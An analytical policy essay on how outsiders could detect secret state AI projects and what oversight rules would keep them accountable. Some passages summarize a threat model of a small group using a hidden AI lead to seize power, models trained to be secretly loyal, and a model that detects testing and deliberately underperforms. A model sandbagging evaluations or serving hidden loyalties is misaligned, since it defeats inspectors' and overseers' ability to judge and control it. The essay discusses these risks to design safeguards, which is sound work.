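Employees can reveal facts about a project that outsiders can't infer from its buildings. The Pentagon announced Project Maven in 2017, but most people didn't know that Google was working on it until employees' objections reached the press in March 2018. Thousands of employees signed a protest letter, and that June Google decided not to renew the contract. The leak revealed both a supplier and a use for its technology. It was fairly easy to leak this information because many Google employees could discuss the work on internal message boards. A project that hired only cleared staff and divided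 them into compartments would have fewer people who could leak, and each of them would know less.

Insiders can also be wrong. In 2023 David Grusch, a former intelligence officer, told Congress that the government had a secret program to recover crashed alien spacecraft. In 2024 the Pentagon office that investigated such claims reported that it had found no evidence of such a program, and that some people had mistaken real secret programs for one. The office had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but its explanation is plausible. Someone who sees only one compartment of an AI project might also misjudge the rest.

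A cleared employee can lawfully report wrongdoing in several ways, but only to other people with access to secrets. Staff and contractors at intelligence agencies can take an "urgent concern", such as a serious abuse or a violation of law, to an inspector general, an internal watchdog. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible, and the head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees in Congress. If the inspector general rejects the complaint, the employee can go to the committees herself, after telling the agency and getting instructions for doing so securely. Pentagon employees and contractors can go to the department's inspector general or to Congress, and the law forbids their employers to punish them for it.

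A disagreement over policy does not count as an urgent concern, so an engineer's belief that a secret AI project was legal but reckless might not qualify.

Officials can also block a complaint. In August 2019 an intelligence officer reported concerns about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The inspector general found the complaint credible, but the acting Director of National Intelligence, following legal advice from the Justice Department, did not send it to Congress within seven days. The committees received it about six weeks after the officer filed it, largely because the inspector general had told them it existed.

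Many federal employees can lawfully tell a reporter about unclassified wrongdoing. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled for Robert MacLean, an air marshal who had revealed a plan to remove marshals from overnight flights. He had broken an agency regulation, but no statute or executive order specifically required him to keep the plan secret. The law that protected MacLean doesn't cover the intelligence agencies or protect people who give classified information to the press.

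Under the Espionage Act, a person who gives a reporter national defense secrets risks up to ten years in prison per count, and courts have not accepted the public interest as a defense. Reality Winner, an NSA contractor, received five years and three months in 2018 for sending a news site one report on Russian election hacking. Jack Teixeira received 15 years for leaking classified documents on Discord. Thomas Drake, a senior NSA official, had complained through official channels about waste and surveillance before he contacted a reporter. Prosecutors brought charges carrying up to 35 years in prison, then dropped them in 2011 when he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor, but by then he had lost his career.

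Reporters run less risk than their sources, since the government has never convicted an American newspaper for publishing secrets. But in April 2025 the Justice Department made it easier for prosecutors to demand reporters' records in leak investigations, so sources can't rely on reporters to keep them anonymous.

Most people who build frontier AI work for private companies and have no security clearance. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with support from both parties, and the House has a companion bill. The act would bar AI companies from punishing employees or contractors who report security failures, violations of federal law or serious dangers to the public. A worker who lost her job could seek reinstatement and double back pay, and a company couldn't make her sign these rights away. The bill went to committee and does not appear to have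 become law. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The bill would cover reports to managers, federal officials and Congress, but not to the press. It might help Congress discover a secret project if a company's ordinary staff noticed something odd, such as a large block of chips they could no longer use. The public would learn about the project only if Congress or the company then chose to disclose it.

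### Permits, contracts and budgets

Data centers usually need air-quality permits because their backup generators burn diesel. Permit applications often give the site's address and owner, and the number and size of the generators. Plans for one Amazon data center for Anthropic include 238 generators. Permits can also confirm estimates from satellite images. For a building at Google's Nebraska site, the cooling capacity in a permit almost exactly matched what Epoch AI had calculated from the fans on the building's cooling towers.

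But a company can apply for a permit under an unfamiliar name, and some local governments don't put their permits online. A permit also records what officials allowed, which may differ from what the company built. In April 2025 aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's data center in Memphis, where the Federation of American Scientists says the permits covered 15.

Outsiders can also learn from water bills. In 2014 the *Salt Lake Tribune* asked the city of Bluffdale, Utah, how much water the NSA's new data center was using. The agency objected that people could use the answer to work out the center's computing power, but a state committee ordered the city to release the records. The NSA was right in principle, since cooling water is a rough guide to the heat that computers produce, though no one could tell from the records what the computers were doing.

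Presidents can exempt some secret sites from environmental disclosure, although the exemption may itself reveal information. In the 1990s, former workers at the Air Force base often called Area 51 sued over the burning of toxic waste there. In 1995, President Clinton exempted the base from releasing classified information about its waste. His published order referred to the Air Force's "operating location near Groom Lake, Nevada", which confirmed that the site existed.

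Procurement notices show what the government is trying to buy. A request for technicians with security clearances to maintain liquid-cooled servers at a military base would suggest an AI project, although the servers might be for weather forecasting or codebreaking. The Pentagon announces most contracts worth at least $7.5 million on the day it awards them, but it leaves out the classified ones.

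Budget totals are too coarse to reveal much. The government publishes one figure for its main intelligence budget, which rose from $71.7 billion in fiscal 2023 to $76.5 billion in fiscal 2024. That $4.8 billion increase could easily include a new AI program costing $1 billion a year without the public being able to tell. A detailed version of the budget that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 was far more useful than the published total because it showed how the money was divided among agencies and purposes.

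### Which facts outsiders could establish

| Evidence | Existence | Scale | Capability | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' silence | A hint, if a whole subject goes quiet | Almost nothing | Nothing | At most the subject of the research |
| Satellite images and power supply | Shows a site, but not whose project it is | Good for a large dedicated site; almost nothing for rented chips | A rough limit on how much training the site could do | Nothing |
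| Chip sales | Little, if a commercial company is the buyer | A rough limit on how many chips could be missing | Nothing directly | Nothing |
| Leaks | Strong, if there are documents | Whatever the source happened to see | The best evidence, but hard to check | The best evidence |
| Permits and utility records | Shows a site and sometimes its owner | Good for power and cooling | Nothing directly | Nothing |
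| Contracts and budgets | Good, if officials publish an entry for the project | Cost, but not the number of chips | Very little | A general purpose at most |

These sources are not fully independent, because Epoch AI finds many of its sites through news reports and company announcements. A project that stayed out of the news might also escape the satellite search. Physical evidence is therefore probably most useful for checking a leak. If an engineer told a reporter that an agency was training a model at a particular site, the reporter could check within days whether the site had enough power. Without the tip, the reporter would have little reason to pick that site from the hundreds of data centers worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts.

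## Rules that would keep a secret project accountable

An agency could train a model that nobody else can match while outsiders see only an ordinary data center. People usually worry that a foreign rival will gain such a hidden lead. Some researchers also worry that whoever controls it could use it against their own country's institutions.

### How a hidden lead could concentrate power

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, set out this argument for Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behavior in AI systems. They draw on work by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, whose *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) asks how a small group could use AI to seize a government. Stix and colleagues write about private companies, but they note that many of the same concerns would apply if a company merged with a government project. The argument has five steps:

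1. A project uses its best model to do AI research, and progress speeds up. This could happen in the open.
2. Most of the gains come from better software, so the project doesn't need many more chips and outsiders notice nothing. This step depends on secrecy, because published test results would reveal the lead.
3. A few people have the only access to a model that is far better than any other at hacking, persuasion or military planning. They could have this access openly, but secrecy helps them keep it, since nobody knows to ask for a share.
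4. AI systems replace the officers, engineers and officials whose help a leader used to need, and who could refuse or talk. A president could do this in public.
5. The group uses its models to take power, or to keep it unlawfully, before anyone can organize against it. This depends heavily on surprise. The group might also have trained the models to be secretly loyal to it, which would work only if independent testers never found out.

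To illustrate the first step, Stix and colleagues assume that better algorithms currently make AI training three times as efficient each year, and that using AI to do the research raises this to nine times. The project would then make a normal year's progress in six months. This doubles the speed of progress, although they describe it as tripling, which would require 27-fold gains a year. After one year, the project could do as much with its chips as an otherwise identical rival with three times as many, and after two years the advantage would be ninefold. An outsider counting chips would miss this advantage. The calculation may overstate it, though, because it assumes that researchers never have to wait for experiments that need more chips.

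Competition would make a hidden lead harder to keep. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research group Forethought, argues that rival developers have the expertise to notice one another's malpractice and a reason to expose it. They also have to sell their best models to keep up, which gives everyone else access. A single state-backed project would remove those pressures. The government could replace them with rules, such as one letting many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them. But it could abandon a rule more easily than a company could ignore its competitors. Forethought calls its analysis a rough note and concludes only tentatively that a single project would be worse.

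The last step, from having a better model to controlling a country, is the least certain. Stix and colleagues suggest that a group could hack into automated military systems or secretly develop new weapons, but the hacking depends on how much of the military runs on AI by then. In a state project, the people at the top would already command the army lawfully. They would probably find it easier to abuse the model in smaller ways, such as spying on opponents. Guariglia (2026), an analyst at the digital-rights group EFF, warned in testimony to a House subcommittee that AI could use someone's web browsing, social media and phone location to work out that she attends a particular mosque. A few officials could do this to thousands of people without a coup, and the victims might never know.

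Disclosure would help most with the risks that depend on secrecy. It would do little to stop a president from openly replacing civil servants with obedient AI systems. Congress would need separate rules on what those systems may do and whose orders they follow.

### The case for secrecy

Secrecy can also protect people from concentrated power. If a dictator stole an American model's weights, he could use them without any of the checks that bind an American agency. Although Arnold has written extensively about the harms of excessive government secrecy, he argues in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025) that the most dangerous models, and the methods for building them, should be state secrets. He thinks AI companies are more like private nuclear facilities than ordinary businesses. He cites findings by Harris and Harris that an attack costing less than $20,000 could paralyze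 a data center, and that hackers can reconstruct the design of a small model from its hardware's power consumption alone.

Arnold also fears that China could gain a monopoly on global power if it developed advanced AGI first. Revealing an American lead might make that more likely by showing China how hard it had to work. Forethought thinks that just creating a single American project could prompt China to speed up and try harder to steal the weights. If so, a government might have a reason to hide the project's existence as well as its methods. But this would help only while the project stayed secret, and Soviet spies learned about the atomic bomb before most of Congress did.

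Supporters of a state project can also argue that it would answer to voters, unlike a private company. Stix and colleagues accept part of this when they warn that companies could acquire state-like powers, such as advanced cyberweapons, without democratic checks. Voters can replace a president and Congress can cut off his funds, but both have much less control over a company that keeps its best model for its own use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that developers have to disclose very little about such models, because most legal duties begin when they release a product. A company's secret lead could therefore be more dangerous than a government's. This is a good argument for public control of the technology but a weak one for secrecy, since voters can't punish abuses they don't know about.

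Most of the security case for secrecy concerns weights, methods and current operations. Legislators first need to know that a project exists and roughly what it costs, and a thief gains little from knowing either. Secrecy and oversight conflict more over capability, because a thief could use the same test scores that overseers need for judging a model's danger to decide whether it is worth stealing.

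### What the government could tell the public

Congress could require the government to publish each year the number of frontier AI projects it runs, their total cost, and roughly how much computing they use. The government already does something similar for intelligence spending.

For fifty years, officials kept even the total intelligence budget secret. In October 1997, after the Federation of American Scientists sued, the CIA disclosed that the year's total was $26.6 billion (Associated Press, 1997). George Tenet, the agency's director, said he would consider releasing later totals only after deciding whether the trends they showed would cause harm, according to the CIA's *DCI Statement on FY97 Intelligence Budget* (1997). He released the 1998 total and then stopped. The Federation of American Scientists' *DNI Discloses National Intelligence Program Budget* quotes his 2003 argument to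 a court that terrorists and foreign governments wanted budget information to calculate American strengths and weaknesses.

In 2007 Congress followed a recommendation of the 9/11 Commission and required the government to publish the total of its main intelligence budget within 30 days of the end of each fiscal year. A president can withhold the total for a year only by sending Congress an unclassified statement that disclosure would damage national security. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence says the government has also published its request for this budget since February 2011. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* says the Pentagon discloses its separate military intelligence total, though no law requires it.

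The Federation of American Scientists' *A New Milestone in Intelligence Budget Disclosure* argues that Tenet was wrong about the danger. The group had sued him, so it was hardly neutral, but the later record supports its view. The government has now published twenty annual totals, the latest $78.1 billion for fiscal 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations*. No official appears to have publicly identified any damage from them. When the Pentagon released its own $30.9 billion total, it said the disclosure put no classified activities at risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW Discloses $31B FY26 Military Intelligence Program Budget*.

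Publishing the total also didn't force officials to publish the rest of the budget. Tenet had promised to "draw a firm line" at the total, and his successors have mostly kept to it. In October 2025, ODNI's *DNI Releases Appropriated Budget Figure For 2025 National Intelligence Program* (2025) ruled out releasing any more of the classified budget.

Without a law requiring disclosure, the public has learned the size of the American nuclear stockpile only when the administration of the day wanted to release it. In May 2010 the Obama administration announced that the United States had 5,113 warheads. Britain published a ceiling for its own stockpile later that month, but Russia and China did not follow. In 2019 the Trump administration refused to release the latest number. The Biden administration published the missing figures in 2021, then released nothing more until July 2024, when it gave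 a total of 3,748. Nobody could learn how to build a warhead from these numbers, and there is no public evidence that they helped an enemy.

Publishing an annual AI total would require more care than publishing the intelligence budget, which covers 18 organizations. If the government had only one frontier AI project, the total would reveal that project's size, and rivals would learn from a sudden jump that a crash program had begun. Officials could reduce the risk by publishing the amount of computing a year late and in broad bands, such as 50,000 to 200,000 advanced chips.

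An executive could evade the rule by calling the work something else. The published intelligence totals leave out some drone programs because collecting intelligence isn't their main purpose, according to UA.News' *Pentagon announces US military intelligence budget of $30.9 billion*, which summarizes a Breaking Defense report. An agency could similarly present a frontier model as a minor part of a cyber program. A rule that counted chips would be harder to evade, because an agency has to buy or rent them whatever it calls the work.

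Congress could also make the secrecy of a project's existence expire after, say, two years unless someone renewed it. The public would then learn that the project existed, but not how its models worked. Disclosure could harm a project that still relied on surprise, so the law would have to allow renewals. These could become routine, as they have for patent secrecy orders.

An expiry date therefore means little if the agency that wants the secrecy also decides whether to extend it. Congress can't give the decision to one of its own committees, because the Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto. It could give the decision to a special court, like the one that approves surveillance, or end the project's funding on the expiry date. Guariglia asked Congress for a broader law on classified information, to restore checks on what he called "a system of executive classification".

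### What Congress could learn

A new joint committee on AI, modeled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, could receive all four facts. With 18 members and about 20 staff, it would be much smaller than the four committees that now oversee defense programs. The same members would hear about both capability and use. Their most useful staff would be engineers who could judge the test reports.

The main security risk would be that foreign spies would try to recruit the roughly 40 people who each knew a great deal. Congress could create the committee through its own rules, but would need a statute to make agencies report to the committee. Officials could still delay the engineers' clearances, give briefings without documents, or withhold information, as Lewis Strauss did in the 1950s. The committee might also come to favor the project it oversees, as critics said the old one did. Congress could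 reduce this risk by rotating the members and giving the minority party its own technical staff.

Banning waived status for frontier AI would be a smaller change. All members of the defense committees, not just their leaders, would then receive details of a secret project's cost and purpose. They would outnumber the members of a joint committee and have less expertise, so Congress might prefer to send the most sensitive details only to the joint committee.

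If the ban covered only the Pentagon, a president could move the project to a nuclear-weapons laboratory or a White House office. If it defined frontier AI by the computing used in training, a project could avoid the ban by adapting a company's finished model, which takes far less computing. The ban would have to cover every department and White House office, and include any project that began with a frontier model. Even then, a president might claim a constitutional right to withhold the information, as presidents often do when they sign disclosure requirements into law.

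Committees would also need to hear from people who don't run the project. Current law gives cleared employees some ways to reach Congress, but Hastings-Woodhouse identifies a gap in its protections. A contractor can report "a substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, which is hard to prove when experts disagree about how likely an AI disaster is. She cites a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. The project could also give each new employee the name of a committee aide cleared to hear about it.

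Only people with clearances would learn what the employee had seen, so the security risk would be low. Some complaints would be mistaken and waste the committee's time. Managers could weaken the channel by strictly compartmentalizing the work or by revoking a complainant's clearance, a decision that courts rarely second-guess. As AI systems took over the research, there would be fewer people to notice anything wrong.

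### Who could check the models

An automated project would still keep logs, and inspectors with direct access to them could see who had instructed a model and what it had done. Inspectors could also test the model themselves, so the joint committee would not have to rely solely on the people running the project for information about its capabilities. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a model may be able to tell when it is being tested and deliberately perform badly, so inspectors would need to compare its test results with its ordinary work.

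Regulators inspect other dangerous industries before anything goes on sale. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at every operating power plant. Stix and colleagues describe how American regulators limit the conditions under which a company can test a new pesticide, and how many people it may expose to a new chemical during test marketing.

Inspection would probably pose a greater security risk than any of the other remedies. The logs of a hacking model would list its targets, and an inspector who worked for a foreign government could do enormous damage. Inspectors could work in pairs on site and take no copies away, but the risk would remain.

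An executive could evade inspectors by running a second copy of the model on hidden machines. To catch this, the inspectors would need to compare the logs with chip purchases and electricity use. The executive could also fire the inspectors. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general. The Secretary of Defense can lawfully stop his department's inspector general from investigating certain sensitive operations, though he has to tell Congress. Inspectors from the Government Accountability Office would be safer, because it works for Congress and the president can't remove its head.

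Congress could also divide control of the project among several agencies. One might hold the weights, a second run the data center, and a third have to approve each new use of the model. Officials in all three would learn a good deal about the project, and none could easily misuse the model alone. But the government would have more people and buildings to protect, and the project might respond too slowly in an emergency.

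The government once divided control of nuclear weapons in a similar way. After World War II, the civilian Atomic Energy Commission kept custody of the bombs that the military would have used. As presidents worried more about responding quickly to a Soviet attack, they transferred the weapons to the military, which held most of them by the early 1960s. An AI project would face similar pressure if officials thought a rival was about to overtake it. Dividing control also offers little protection against a president, who can replace the heads of all three agencies. It would work better against a rogue official or a small group inside the project.

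### One program under the new rules

Suppose the Pentagon starts a $6 billion-a-year program with 100,000 advanced chips. Its engineers train a model to break into foreign networks, then use the model to speed up their own AI research. Officials could now make it a waived program. If Congress adopted all seven remedies, including the joint committee, people outside the program could learn the following:

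| Fact | Now, as a waived program | The public, under the new rules | Congress and inspectors, under the new rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | At most 12 members of Congress in any detail | The number of government projects rises by one; the program itself becomes public when its secrecy expires | The joint committee, before work starts |
| Scale | The same 12 learn the cost but not necessarily the number of chips | The total cost of all government projects, and a band for their chips, a year late | The joint committee learns the exact cost and number of chips, and inspectors check them |
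| Capability | The same 12 receive a brief description | Nothing | Inspectors run their own tests and report to the joint committee |
| Use | Some members hear about certain foreign operations, but perhaps not about the model | Nothing | Inspectors read the logs and tell the joint committee about each kind of use |

The most important change is that Congress would learn about the automated research, which is how a hidden lead would grow. No present rule clearly requires officials to report this research, because it is neither a covert action nor a cyber operation. If the inspectors saw the model doing most of the program's research, the committee could ask, before the lead became very large, who had access to the new versions.

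Suppose the president then ordered the program to copy its weights to a site that the inspectors couldn't enter. The inspectors might notice the transfer in the logs and tell the committee within a day. Congress could respond by cutting off the program's money, but this would require a majority in both houses and could take months. The president could also veto the bill, though a veto wouldn't keep the program funded if its money was due to run out anyway. Short funding periods would therefore give the committee more power than a right to information alone.

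The rules would not cover a company that developed the same model with its own money and let a few officials use it informally. Stix and colleagues recommend that companies tell selected government agencies what a powerful model can do before using it internally. That would help an honest government prepare for the model, but it would not expose officials who were already involved. Congress could close part of this gap by requiring companies to send the same information to the joint committee.
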